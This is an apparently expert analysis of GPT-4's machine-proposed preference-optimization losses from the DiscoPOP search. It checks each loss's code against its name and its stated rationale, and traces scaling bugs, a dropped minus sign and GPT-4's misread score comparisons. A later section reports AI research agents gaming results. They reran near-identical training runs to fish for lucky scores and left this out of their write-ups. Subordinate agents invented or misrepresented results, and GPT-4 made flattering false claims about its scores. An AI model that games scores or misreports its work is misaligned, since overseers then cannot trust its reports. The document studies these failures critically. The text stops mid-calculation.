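These numbers describe the losses better than their names. AQL pushes harder than DPO at the start and much less once ρ is large. The change comes at ρ = 20, where the hinge loss reaches zero and AQL's push drops from 0.86 to 0.14, so that value is a rough target for each pair. If AQL is better than DPO, this target is a far more plausible cause than a quantile that moves by 0.005.

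The code for CELL, the "combined exponential + logistic loss", computes what the name describes. But at ρ = -100 its slope is a hundred times as steep as at zero. Each update covers 128 pairs, so one pair that the model gets badly wrong can outweigh most of the others. If its label is wrong, the pair that should be ignored has the most influence on the update. For DiscoPOP, the slope at zero has the opposite sign from DPO's.

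The code for PADLL, the "performance adaptive decay logistic loss", matches its rationale most closely. GPT-4 proposed giving less weight to choices "heavily mismatched with the reference", in case they were outliers or errors. The code halves the weight, from 0.9 to 0.45, of pairs on which the model has moved the wrong way. The gradient with respect to ρ is about 7.4 times as large at ρ = -40 as at ρ = 40 for DPO, and 3.7 times as large for PADLL.

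The match is imperfect in three ways:

- The comment in the code calls the halving a penalty, but it is a discount. A reader who relied on the comment would expect these pairs to count for more.
- The code ignores how large the mismatch is. A pair at ρ = -0.1 gets the same discount as one at ρ = -200, although only the second is "heavily" mismatched.
- A negative ρ means a mismatch with the preference label. A pair at ρ = 50 has moved just as far from the reference model as one at ρ = -50, but it gets no discount.

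PADLL also jumps at zero, from 0.312 just below ρ = 0 to 0.624 at ρ = 0. Below zero, the loss stays under 0.624 until ρ falls to about -22, so a pair that slips from 0 to -10 lowers the recorded loss even though the model has got worse on it. Training still pushes ρ up, because it follows the slope, and the loss falls as ρ rises on both sides of the jump. But someone watching a chart of the average loss could misjudge whether the model is improving.

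According to its code comments, PFL aims to emphasize incorrect predictions. The code counts a prediction as correct when the trained model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, regardless of the reference model's probabilities. It halves a logistic loss for correct pairs and doubles a hinge loss for incorrect ones. At the start of training, the loss does push eight times as hard on an incorrect pair as on a correct one.

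The hinge loss reaches zero at ρ = 1. Suppose the reference model favours the rejected answer by 30 units of log-probability. A gap that large is plausible because the probability of a whole answer falls with its length. In the official DPO model, for example, the average log-probability of a chosen answer was about -430. When ρ reaches 1, the trained model still favours the rejected answer by 29 units, and the code still classes the pair as incorrect, but the pair's loss is zero and it contributes no gradient.

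### Changes that only rescale the loss

The number 0.9 appears in several of GPT-4's losses, but its effect varies. In DBAQL, it divides βρ inside the logistic function, which is the same as raising β. In PADLL, it multiplies the whole loss, which makes almost no difference.

A constant factor in the loss usually cancels out in AdamW, the procedure that turns slopes into changes to the model. AdamW divides each step by a running average of the size of recent slopes, so if the factor makes every slope 10% smaller, the average shrinks by 10% too. The factor can still matter when there is a cap on the overall size of the slopes, which Hugging Face's software sets at 1.0 by default, because rescaling the loss can change which steps hit that cap. Even so, a reader can cross out PADLL's 0.9 and treat the loss as DPO with half weight for negative ρ.

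The 0.9 factor in PADLL seems to be left over from the loss GPT-4 proposed just before it, a "decaying weights" loss in which 0.9 was the rate of decay. The rationale for that loss was to give more importance to the model's recent decisions, on the assumption that they better reflect its current state, but its code weights pairs by their position in the batch. With two pairs, the weights are 0.9 and 1, which normalize to 0.47 and 0.53.

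A pair's position in the batch has nothing to do with its age, because the pairs come from a fixed dataset and the software shuffles them by default. None of the answers are decisions by the model in training. The loss is half of DPO's loss with a small random difference in weight between two pairs, and AdamW cancels the factor of one half. The proposed loss scored only 0.016 below DPO.

This harmless mistake could become serious with other hardware or settings. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists 64 pairs per device among the settings for reproducing DiscoPOP. This number doesn't affect the DiscoPOP formula, which treats each pair separately. But with the decaying-weights loss, the weights for 64 pairs would fall from 1 to 0.0013, and the batch would carry only as much information as about 19 equally weighted pairs. Any loss that uses a batch position, average or variance needs to be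 checked against the number of pairs the function receives.

### What happens when β changes

In DPO, β and ρ appear only as the product βρ, so doubling β halves the ρ at which the loss reaches any given value, and the curve otherwise keeps its shape. A new loss has this property only if the code multiplies ρ by β before doing anything else with it.

Lu and colleagues found that five of the seven losses in their catalogue broke this rule: DiscoPOP, DBAQL, AQL, AQFL and PFL. They published corrected formulas with a second constant, τ, fixed at 0.05. In the table, m stands for the threshold that AQL and AQFL each calculate.

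| Loss | Expression in GPT-4's code | Corrected expression |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoPOP | σ(ρ) as the blending weight | σ(βρ/τ) |
| DBAQL | σ(variance of ρ) | σ(variance of βρ/τ) |
| AQL | σ(βm - βρ) | σ(τm - βρ) |
| AQFL | distance of ρ from m | distance of βρ/τ from m |
| PFL | both losses applied to ρ | both losses applied to βρ/τ |

They made the same replacement where ρ is used to calculate m. When β is 0.05, βρ/τ equals ρ and the correction changes nothing, so the scores from the search still apply to these losses. Sakana AI's page for the released model, *DiscoPOP-zephyr-7b-gemma*, shows the uncorrected code.

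In DBAQL's original code, changing β can also change the loss function. Suppose an engineer doubles β to 0.1 to change how far the model may drift, and the typical values of ρ halve as a result. Two pairs whose values of ρ would have differed by 4 now differ by 2. This lowers c from 0.9997 to 0.88 and raises the weight on the exponential loss from 0.0003 to 0.12. With the correction, c stays at 0.9997.

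The same fault matters much less in AQL, where it shifts the argument of the blending weight by β × 0.5. This shift is 0.025 with the β used in the search, and would be only 0.05 if β were doubled.

PFL's code contains no β, so it behaves as if β were 1, twenty times the value used in the rest of the search. The logistic part of its loss is therefore close to zero once ρ reaches 5. PFL differs from DPO in its effective β as well as in its two-branch design, and either difference could explain a poor result, such as its low win rate on AlpacaEval.

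The search could not have exposed any of these faults, because it trained every candidate with β = 0.05. Losses outside the catalogue have them too. GPT-4's "focal" loss multiplies DPO's loss by (1 - σ(ρ))² to concentrate training on hard examples. Without β in that weight, almost every pair soon counts as easy. At ρ = 5, the gradient is about 1/400 of DPO's, and the average ρ in the official DPO model was 32.

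Lu and colleagues report that even the corrected version of DiscoPOP struggled to converge in the film-review experiment when β was 0.01 or lower, or 2.5 or higher. Someone who selects DiscoPOP in Hugging Face's software also needs to set β deliberately, because the default is 0.1, twice the value used in the search. τ is a separate setting with a default of 0.05.

The printed formulas also need checking against the code. Lu and colleagues' summary table shows PFL's losses applied to βρ, but the code that was scored applies them to ρ. One line of their DiscoPOP formula reverses the sign of the logistic part, and a line in the appendix reverses the sign inside the exponential, which would make the loss grow as the model improves. AQFL's formula has a misplaced bracket. These are probably typos, but an engineer who implemented the loss from the wrong line would train with a different objective.

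### Misnamed losses can still be good losses

Reading the code is enough to rule out the moving quantile as the reason for DBAQL's score, because the quantile never affects the output. It also nearly rules out the quantile's movement as the reason for AQL's score. Recency cannot explain the result of the decaying-weights loss, because the code contains no measure of it. Testing any of these points by experiment would have taken many training runs, because MT-Bench scores are noisy.

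A loss can be good even if its name or stated rationale is inaccurate, because the scores came from the code. For example, AQL's rough target of ρ = 20 may be a good idea, even though GPT-4 never described it. In the catalogue, accurate names don't go with better results. CELL does what its name describes but scored below DPO on AlpacaEval, while AQFL, which doesn't compute the quantile it is named for, had the highest length-controlled win rate against GPT-4. Seven losses with one training run each are too few to show a pattern in either direction.

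Reading the code also can't establish that a feature helps. PADLL does halve the weight of pairs with negative ρ, but its score might be the same without the halving, or the halving might help for reasons unrelated to outliers. A mismatch between a loss's name and its code does change how an engineer should handle the loss. Someone who wants to improve DBAQL and trusts its name might use several training runs to tune the quantile's adaptation rate, a constant that has no effect on the result.

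## Checking the model's stated reasons against its own results

In the "thought" field, GPT-4 also writes claims about the scores, such as which candidate beat which and why. Readers can check many of these claims without training a model, because the scores appear next to them in the log. Lu and colleagues publish one complete run, in which GPT-4 made 18 proposals. Four failed the unit tests, and of the 14 that received a score, only PADLL (7.941) beat DPO (7.8875).

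The table lists those 14 in order. GPT-4 had the scores of four human-made losses in its context throughout: DPO at 7.8875, the hinge loss at 7.881, IPO at 7.840 and KTO at 7.603. IPO is a squared loss that pulls ρ towards a fixed target, which is 10 when β is 0.05. In the last column, "correct" means the record supports the claim, "false" means the scores or the code contradict it, and "unsupported" means nothing in the log tests it.

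| Candidate | Reason given before the test | Score | GPT-4's reading of the score | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with a margin of 0.1 | A buffer makes learning more robust | 7.709 | Beat the hinge loss and IPO, but not DPO | False: hinge and IPO scored higher |
| Adaptive margin | Penalizes confident mistakes more | 7.519 | No improvement, perhaps too much variability or penalization | Correct; cause unsupported |
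| DPO plus hinge | Keeps the benefits of both | 7.738 | Slightly better than DPO | False: 0.15 lower |
| Two parts DPO, half a part hinge | DPO's part accounts for confidence | 7.856 | An improvement, so balancing the parts helps | Correct only against the previous candidate; cause unsupported |
| Annealed blend | Shifts from DPO to hinge as confidence grows | 7.669 | Worse than the last blend, perhaps too abrupt a shift | Correct; cause plausible but untested |
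| Squared DPO | Penalizes mistakes more smoothly | 7.601 | Disappointing, perhaps too harsh on hard pairs | Correct; cause unsupported |
| Focal loss | Concentrates on hard pairs | 7.841 | A "moderate effect", so hard pairs deserve priority | Correct only against the previous candidate; cause unsupported |
| Temperature scaling | Softens overconfident predictions | 7.869 | A positive impact, perhaps from better calibration | Correct only against the previous candidate; cause unsupported |
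| Label smoothing, second attempt | Discourages overconfidence | 6.425 | A large drop, so label smoothing may not suit the task | Correct about the drop; cause false |
| Decaying weights | Favours recent decisions | 7.872 | A "slight increase", so recency can help | Correct only against earlier candidates; cause false |
| PADLL | Discounts likely outliers and errors | 7.941 | A slight improvement, so adjusting for correctness is promising | Correct; cause unsupported |
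| PADLL with a margin | Also discounts correct but hesitant choices | 7.613 | Ineffective, perhaps too punitive near the boundary | Correct; cause unsupported |
| Separate terms for each answer, with margins | Separates the trained model from the reference | 7.525 | The static margin did not help | Correct about the result; cause unsupported |
| Certainty scaling | Ties the loss to the model's certainty | 7.331 | None, because the log ends here | |

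### Comparisons between scores

Two of GPT-4's 13 comparisons are false. It wrote that the margin loss had outperformed the hinge loss and IPO, but the margin loss scored 0.17 below the hinge loss and 0.13 below IPO. It also wrote that the sum of the DPO and hinge losses had slightly outperformed "the baseline logistic log loss", which is DPO, but the sum scored 0.15 lower. GPT-4 may have confused DPO with its own "logistic margin loss", which the sum did beat by 0.028, although it wrote "baseline".

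Four more comparisons hold only if GPT-4 was comparing against one of its own earlier candidates. The temperature-scaled loss, for instance, scored 0.028 above the focal loss before it but 0.019 below DPO. This loss is DPO with ρ divided by 2, so the comparison with DPO isolates the effect of the temperature.

It is less clear which earlier score the "slight increase" of the decaying-weights loss refers to. The loss scored 1.45 higher than the previous candidate's 6.425, which is not a slight rise. GPT-4 may have meant an increase over its own best score so far, 7.869. The new loss beat that by 0.003, equivalent to half a point on one of the 160 grades, and was still 0.016 behind DPO.

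In all twelve readings after the first, GPT-4 reported some success when a candidate scored higher than the previous scored candidate, and failure when it scored lower. The comparison with DPO, which mattered most for the search, had little influence on whether GPT-4 reported success. As a result, all six comparisons that are false or only partly true make a candidate look better than it was.

The feedback may have encouraged this, since each message contained only the new score. A program could easily have added the candidate's rank and the difference between its score and DPO's.

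GPT-4 misreported the scores, but its statement may still be close to the truth about the losses. The first margin loss is almost identical to DPO, so its low score was probably noise, and with more training runs it might well have matched the hinge loss. However, GPT-4 never mentioned during the run that a difference in scores might be due to chance.

### Causes inferred from a single number

GPT-4 usually explained why a candidate had done well or badly. No experiment in the log tests these explanations, and some of them fit the logged results poorly.

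GPT-4 claimed that balancing the DPO and hinge losses is beneficial after it changed the mixture from equal parts to four parts DPO and one part hinge, which is less balanced. DPO alone and the hinge loss alone had both scored higher than either mixture, so the scores are, if anything, evidence against mixing.

GPT-4 also interpreted two consecutive results in conflicting ways. It suggested that the squared loss had failed because it penalized difficult examples too much, then took the focal loss's score as evidence that "prioritizing hard examples has some merit." Both losses give hard pairs more relative weight than DPO does, and both scored below DPO. The squared loss pushes about ten times as hard as DPO on a pair at ρ = -100, so the first explanation is at least consistent with the code. But CELL, from another part of the search, pushes about 75 times as hard as DPO there and scored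 7.925.

GPT-4's guess about why the annealed blend scored low was better. It suggested that the shift from DPO to the hinge loss might have been "too aggressive", and the code makes the shift over a very narrow range of ρ. The blending weight is σ(ρ), with no β, so the hinge loss's share rises from 12% at ρ = -2 to 88% at ρ = 2. The hinge loss is larger than DPO's loss in this range, so the total rises from 0.787 to 0.870 as ρ increases. Every pair starts at ρ = 0, so training begins by pushing ρ down when it should push it up. That could explain the low score, although DiscoPOP's loss also increases with ρ at zero, and it scored 7.916.

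GPT-4 attributed the score of 7.525 to a "static margin", but a margin of 0.1 is negligible once the code multiplies it by β. When it explained the score, GPT-4 did not mention a much larger change: the code replaced ρ with a separate term for each answer. These terms required the chosen answer to become more likely than under the reference model and the rejected answer to become less likely, whereas DPO only requires the chosen answer to become more likely relative to the rejected one.

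The error messages gave GPT-4 more information than the scores did, but it did not always apply its own diagnoses in the code. Three of the four rejected proposals failed because they returned one average instead of a value per pair. After the second of these, GPT-4 correctly wrote that the calculation should be "on a per-example basis." Its next function averaged over the pairs again, although GPT-4 wrote in an adjacent comment that the code would keep the required shape.

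The other rejected proposal produced an error about a missing value. GPT-4 then generated a revision described as "with added checks", but the revised code contains none. Neither version uses the trained model's probability for the rejected answer. This probably caused the error, since a test that looks for a gradient on every input would find none for that probability.

### A lost minus sign

The label-smoothing result needs explaining more than any other in the run, because its score of 6.425 is 1.46 below DPO's, a far larger gap than noise is likely to produce. Label smoothing is a standard classification technique that replaces a target of 1 with something like 0.9, which discourages a model from becoming completely certain. GPT-4 concluded that the technique "may not align well with the objective of RLHF", the training of language models on human preferences, but the code suggests a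 different cause.

Write p for σ(βρ), the probability that the loss assigns to the chosen answer being the better one. The code adds two cross-entropy terms and halves the sum. Cross-entropy with a target t is

-t × log p - (1 - t) × log(1 - p),

and it is lowest when p equals t. The calculation then goes as follows.

1. The first term has a target of 0.9, so it equals -0.9 × log p - 0.1 × log(1 - p). This is ordinary label smoothing.
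2. The second term has a target of 0 but uses the same p, so it equals -log(1 - p). It is lowest when p is 0, which means complete confidence in the *rejected* answer.
3. Half the sum is -0.45 × log p - 0.55 × log(1 - p), which is cross-entropy with a target of 0.45.
4. The slope of this loss with respect to βρ is p - 0.45, so the loss is lowest at p = 0.45.
5. At that point βρ = log(0.45/0.55) ≈ -0.20. Dividing by 0.05 gives ρ ≈ -4.

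The loss therefore rewards a slight preference for the rejected answer, relative to the reference model. At the start of training p is 0.5 and the slope is 0.05, so the first updates push ρ down. The small slope does little to shrink these updates, because AdamW largely cancels the overall scale of the gradients. A pair that reached ρ = 32, the average in the official DPO model, would have p = 0.83 and a slope of 0.38, so this loss would push ρ back down, even though DPO is designed to raise it.

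The first term alone is lowest at p = 0.9, or ρ ≈ 44. In GPT-4's first attempt, the whole loss was lowest close to this, at ρ ≈ 45. The second term in that version had a weight of 0.05 and used -βρ where the later version uses βρ. With the minus sign, a target of 0 favours the chosen answer. The unit tests rejected the first attempt only because it returned an average.

Deleting the average from the last line would have fixed the first version. GPT-4 instead rewrote the function and accidentally dropped the minus sign. In its "thought" for the new version, it discussed only the shape of the output. The function still passed the unit tests because it returned one valid number per pair.

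GPT-4 was right that the implementation "didn't work as intended", but it attributed the failure to label smoothing itself and did not propose it again in this run. The log contains no evidence about whether label smoothing helps preference optimization. In Lu and colleagues' image-classification study, GPT-4's first proposal was a label-smoothed loss, which became part of a combination that beat the standard loss. Restoring the minus sign and training again would test whether label smoothing helps and whether the missing sign caused the failure.

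The run's last candidate, the certainty-scaled loss, offers a rough cross-check. It multiplies a logistic loss by the average distance between the trained model's log-probabilities and the reference model's. That distance is zero at the start, so the loss on every pair is already at its minimum of zero, and moving the model cannot lower it. The candidate's score of 7.331 may therefore be close to what the starting model would get without preference training. If so, the label-smoothing loss left the model about 0.9 points worse than it began, as one would expect from training in the wrong direction.

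### Whether a false lesson matters

A defender of the search could argue that a bad reason does no harm if it leads to a good loss. PADLL is a good test of this argument because it came right after the most doubtful lesson in the run. GPT-4 took the decaying-weights result as a sign that recency helps, which neither the scores nor the code supports, and proposed making the decay adapt to each choice. PADLL was the only proposal in the run to beat DPO.

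PADLL also did fairly well on other tasks. It had the highest AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 of any loss Lu and colleagues tested, 2.84 points above the team's DPO model. Its lead was about two standard errors over that model and 1.4 standard errors over the official DPO model. On Reddit summarization, PADLL led DPO by a point or less on three of four measures. It trailed by 6.7 points on the fourth, the length-controlled comparison with summaries that people preferred. With one training run per loss, this is modest evidence that PADLL is useful, but better than the evidence for most of the catalogue.

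The false lesson may have contributed very little to PADLL, though. Only the word "decay" and the inconsequential factor of 0.9 visibly carried over from the decaying-weights loss. GPT-4 gave a separate reason for PADLL's discount on mismatched pairs, and nothing in the log contradicts it. PADLL therefore shows that a false lesson doesn't necessarily ruin the next proposal, but we can't tell from the log alone whether the lesson helped GPT-4 arrive at PADLL.

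Other misreadings visibly harmed the run. GPT-4 dropped label smoothing without a fair test. After wrongly claiming that the first margin loss had beaten two established losses, it kept proposing losses with margins. The four scored candidates with a margin got 7.709, 7.519, 7.613 and 7.525, all well below DPO.

Later candidates did not score higher on average, as they should have if GPT-4's lessons had been accumulating. The first seven averaged 7.70 and the last seven averaged 7.51, or 7.69 if the label-smoothing failure is excluded. One noisy run can't rule out learning, and Lu and colleagues describe a more encouraging pattern in the image-classification study, where GPT-4 tuned a label-smoothed loss, tried a squared error that improved the score, and then combined the two for a further gain.

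The defence also applies only to the search. Someone who reads the log to learn about preference optimization, or who passes its lessons to another model, relies on what the model wrote as well as the scores. That reader would conclude that recency helps and label smoothing doesn't.

### Newer research agents

GPT-4 is an old model by now, and a better one might not make the same errors in its comparisons. Besides proposing functions, newer systems plan experiments, run them and write up the results, so their explanations reach readers as finished papers.

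*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), an early example from several members of the DiscoPOP team, described a system that produced whole machine learning papers for less than $15 each. After each experiment, a language model received the results, took notes in the style of a laboratory journal and planned the next experiment, for up to five rounds. It then wrote the paper from those notes and was instructed to use only real experimental results.

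That instruction guards against invented numbers but not against a wrong explanation of real ones, which could pass from the notes into the next experiment and then into the paper. The system's automated reviewer, built on GPT-4o, was about as accurate as human reviewers at predicting which conference papers had been accepted, with a balanced accuracy of 65% against 66%. But it read only the text of the paper, so a reviewer like this could not have found the lost minus sign in GPT-4's code.

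Human peer review gives limited protection too. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that one of three papers from its system scored above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop. Reviewers rarely check every line, and *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, warns that a paper can seem sound even if nobody ran its experiments as described.

Owen and Bye (2026) ran a test much closer to the DiscoPOP search for the research group Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for the later stages of a language model's training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong baseline to beat and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method that neither model had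 seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that part seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to.

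In their write-ups, both agents described their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Both had also repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances of a lucky score. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol did not mention it.

This failure differs from GPT-4's, which was to get the numbers wrong with the correct ones in view. The newer agents' transcripts show that both recognized the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Owen and Bye can't say how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Still, someone judging a proposed method could find information in the transcripts that the polished explanation left out.

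Two later models, which had probably seen SDPO in their training data, still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO, which its write-up did not mention. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO, dropped it after several poor results, and presented another change as its main novelty, though that change contributed little to the score.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that agents were more honest but had similar trouble with inference. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 for model use and computing credits. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers. They rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, partly because the conclusions did not follow from the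 evidence.

One agent had to find a way to detect when new data fall outside what a model for tabular data can handle. It tried six approaches, discarded them all within fourteen hours and spent the remaining days arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called drawing that conclusion from a few failed signals "a huge leap". GPT-4 made a similar leap when it dismissed label smoothing after a single faulty implementation.

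In its own final review, the agent had noted that a negative result from six hand-designed statistics did not settle the question. But across about fifteen rounds of revision in the study, the agents mostly responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they did not design a stronger experiment. A repeat of this project with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same weaknesses.

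Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive result. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them. In the repeat, Sol registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding, although the same model had concealed its reruns in Epoch AI's test. The tasks may explain the difference. Epoch AI asked for a score above a baseline, which is also the goal of a search over losses, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper. The study can't confirm this explanation because it covered only two research questions and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers.

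Its logs record five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result. The agent in charge had instructions to double-check such work, and it caught all five before they reached the final draft.

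## Testing the researchers' explanation of DiscoPOP

GPT-4 usually had only a single number to work from when it explained a score, while the human researchers who explained DiscoPOP had the loss curve, training records and results on several tasks. The researchers were also modest about their findings. Sakana AI calls the work "an initial analysis" and qualifies most of its suggestions with "potentially" or "hypothesize".

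Lu and colleagues suggest that the DiscoPOP loss blends two simpler losses in a way that suits both small and large differences between answers. They also suggest that the part of its curve that slopes the wrong way might add randomness or create a curriculum, an order in which the model learns its examples, and that a dip in the curve might catch pairs with wrong labels. They tested only the last idea, but the formula is short enough for a reader to check much of the rest by hand.

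### The formula and its curve

DiscoPOP mixes DPO's loss with an exponential loss:

loss = (1 - w) × log(1 + exp(-βρ)) + w × exp(-βρ), where w = σ(βρ/τ).

With β and τ both at 0.05, as in the search, the weight w equals σ(ρ). It rises from almost 0 to almost 1 as ρ goes from -5 to 5, a narrow range given that ρ averaged about 32 in the official DPO model. DiscoPOP is therefore close to DPO's loss when ρ is well below zero and close to an exponential loss when ρ is well above zero. It switches quickly between the two around zero, where every pair starts.

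In the table, "push" again means steepness with respect to βρ. A positive push raises ρ, and a negative push lowers it.

| ρ | Weight on the exponential loss | DiscoPOP loss | DiscoPOP push | DPO push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -100 | 0.00 | 5.007 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| -10 | 0.00 | 0.974 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| -2.37 | 0.09 | 0.786 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.847 | -0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.44 | 0.81 | 0.878 | 0 | 0.48 |
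| 5 | 0.99 | 0.777 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.368 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

As ρ increases, the loss falls to a local minimum at ρ = -2.37, rises to a local maximum at ρ = 1.44, and falls from there on. The loss is therefore non-convex, because the slope of a convex curve never decreases from left to right, and this slope changes from positive to negative at the maximum.

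The climb comes from the handover. At ρ = 0 the calculation goes as follows:

1. DPO's loss has a slope of -0.5 with respect to βρ, and the exponential loss has a slope of -1. Each has a weight of one half, so together they contribute -0.75.
2. The weight is also moving towards the exponential loss, at a rate of 0.25 per unit of ρ, or 0.25/0.05 = 5 per unit of βρ.
3. The exponential loss equals 1 here and DPO's loss equals 0.693, so moving weight to the exponential loss raises the total by 5 × 0.307 = 1.53.
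4. The sum is 1.53 - 0.75 = +0.78.

Each loss alone falls as ρ rises, but the blend increases because it shifts weight from a smaller loss to a larger one. GPT-4's code comments describe the blending but don't mention this effect.

### Small and large differences

Lu and colleagues write that the exponential term dominates when ρ is large and positive, and that this "emphasizes larger differences more strongly." The term does dominate there, but this has almost no effect on the loss because the logistic term, log(1 + exp(-βρ)), is very nearly equal to the exponential term, exp(-βρ), when βρ is large. At ρ = 100, the logistic loss is 0.00672 and the exponential loss is 0.00674.

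The exponential loss does make a difference to the slope, which is 1 + exp(-βρ) times as steep as that of DPO's loss. This ratio is 2 at ρ = 0 and approaches 1 as ρ grows. In the full DiscoPOP formula, the handover between the two losses cancels the advantage near zero, so the ratio peaks at about 1.7 near ρ = 5.5, then falls to 1.37 by ρ = 20 and 1.05 by ρ = 60. DiscoPOP therefore puts its extra emphasis on pairs that the model has only just begun to get right, which is the opposite of the stated explanation.

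The other half of the explanation, that the logistic loss "can handle moderate differences well" when ρ is negative, is more reasonable. An exponential loss alone pushes extremely hard on pairs that the model gets badly wrong, as in CELL. DiscoPOP switches off the exponential loss when ρ is negative and never pushes harder than 1 there. This avoids a problem that the exponential loss would have caused, but it can't explain an advantage over DPO, because DiscoPOP and DPO are the same when ρ is negative.

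Lu and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that a good objective may need to blend logistic and exponential losses. Their catalogue gives little support to this. CELL and DBAQL also blend the two but did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval, while PADLL and AQFL did better than DPO without an exponential loss.

It is easy to find a rival explanation that looks more convincing than the researchers', because anyone who tries enough features on a handful of scores will find one that nearly fits. One such feature is how much harder each loss pushes on a pair that the model gets wrong (ρ = -40) than on one it gets narrowly right (ρ = 10). The ratio is 8.4 for CELL, 2.3 for DPO, 1.5 for DiscoPOP and 1.2 for PADLL. Their AlpacaEval win rates rise in that order, from 10.27% to 14.07%, which would suggest that a loss works better when it puts less extra weight on mistakes. But AQL doesn't fit, because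 its ratio is 1.1, the lowest of the five, and its win rate was slightly below DPO's.

### A first step towards the rejected answer

Every pair starts at ρ = 0, where DPO's slope is -0.5 and DiscoPOP's is +0.78. Because each loss has the same slope for every pair at the start, DiscoPOP's first gradient is DPO's multiplied by about -1.57. AdamW largely cancels differences in scale, so DiscoPOP's first update is close to the reverse of DPO's and teaches the model to favour the *rejected* answers.

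Lu and colleagues described DiscoPOP's odd behavior at this point as "negative gradients". However, its gradient with respect to ρ is positive there, which is surprising because DPO's is negative. They may have been describing the direction of the update.

Other preference losses don't start like this. IPO can also push ρ down, but *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a paper on teaching models new facts with preference data, notes that IPO starts in the same direction as DPO and reverses only for pairs beyond its target margin. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), a theoretical paper on why preference training can make chosen answers less likely, assumes that the loss is decreasing around the starting point. The common losses it lists meet that condition, except on pairs whose loss is already zero. DiscoPOP doesn't, so the paper's results don't automatically apply to DiscoPOP's first steps.

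In the film-review experiment, about 92% of the training pairs ended up beyond the ridge. If each pair had moved independently, all of them would have settled in the valley at -2.37, and the trained model would have leaned slightly towards bad answers.

The likely reason is that all the pairs train the same model, so an update computed from some pairs also shifts ρ for the others, by different amounts. As the values of ρ spread out, fewer of them lie in the narrow range where the push is reversed. If they follow a bell curve centred on zero, the average push is -0.78 with no spread, about zero at a standard deviation of 3, and +0.23 at 5. In the official DPO model, the standard deviation was at least about 20 by the end of training. A modest spread is enough to reverse the direction of training, although the average push is only a rough guide because some pairs move the model more than others.

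On this picture, the loss could act as a kind of curriculum, because pairs that the general drift carries over the ridge are then pushed strongly onwards, while the rest stay in the valley. The suggestion about randomness is harder to interpret, because the formula contains nothing random. Lu and colleagues report no experiment on either idea.

They do report one result that fits the reversed start. In the training records for DPO, the hinge loss, PADLL and DiscoPOP, DiscoPOP had the lowest accuracy, meaning the share of pairs for which ρ is above zero. A loss with a local minimum at -2.37 should do badly on that measure, since every pair that stays near the minimum counts as wrong.

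It is unclear why a model that is worse at ranking the two answers should write better ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not strongly correlated with the MT-Bench score. Accuracy is measured on answers that other models wrote, while MT-Bench grades the model's own, so a model could well do worse on one and better on the other. Pairs just below zero may also lower accuracy without affecting what the model writes. The simplest possibility is that there is no real difference on MT-Bench to explain, because DiscoPOP's lead over DPO there was far smaller than the likely noise.

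### A near-twin that scored badly

The annealed blend from the published run is a natural comparison because it is DiscoPOP with the hinge loss in place of the exponential loss. Near zero, the hinge loss 1 - βρ is almost the same as exp(-βρ). At ρ = 2, for instance, they equal 0.900 and 0.905.

The two blends therefore have the same slope of +0.78 at the start and a valley in the same place. Their ridges are at 1.35 and 1.44. They diverge only at larger ρ. At ρ = 10, the push is 1.0 for the annealed blend and 0.61 for DiscoPOP. Beyond ρ = 20, the annealed blend has no push, while DiscoPOP still has one that gradually weakens.

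The annealed blend scored 7.669 and DiscoPOP 7.916. The valley can't explain this difference, because if the difference is real, its cause must lie on the right, where the curves differ. If it is noise, the scores provide no evidence about the valley's effect.

GPT-4 blamed the low score on too abrupt a shift between the two losses. The human researchers, who were explaining a higher score, suggested that the non-convex region this same shift creates was "potentially helpful". Both explanations sound sensible, but neither would have predicted the score that the other was meant to explain.

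### The noisy-label test

The idea about labels has a plausible mechanism. If a judge marked the worse of two answers as the better one, DPO would keep training the model toward that preference, and at ρ = -2.37 it would still push with a strength of 0.53. DiscoPOP's push is zero at that point, so a mislabelled pair could stay in the valley without disturbing the rest of training.

Lu and colleagues tested this on the film-review data, where the model learns to prefer positive reviews. Each review comes with a score from a separate sentiment classifier, equal to the log-probability that the review is positive minus the log-probability that it is negative. If two reviews in a pair have similar scores, the label is hard to get right. The pairs between the valley and the ridge, 1.35% of the training set, had an average score gap of 0.981, against 3.9 for the other pairs. Lu and colleagues take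 this as support for their hypothesis.

The published analysis has two errors that need correcting first. It labels the turning points, -2.3714 and 1.44012, as values of βρ, but they fit ρ. Putting ρ = -2.3714 into the formula gives a loss of 0.7859, the value printed beside it, while βρ = -2.3714 would give 2.46.

The other slip changes the conclusion. The paper's table gives the average gap and the share of pairs for each region, so the regions should add up to the reported average for the whole training set, 3.861. As printed, they give

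0.0622 × 4.086 + 0.0135 × 0.981 + 0.9243 × 1.141 = 1.322.

Exchanging the averages for the two outer regions gives

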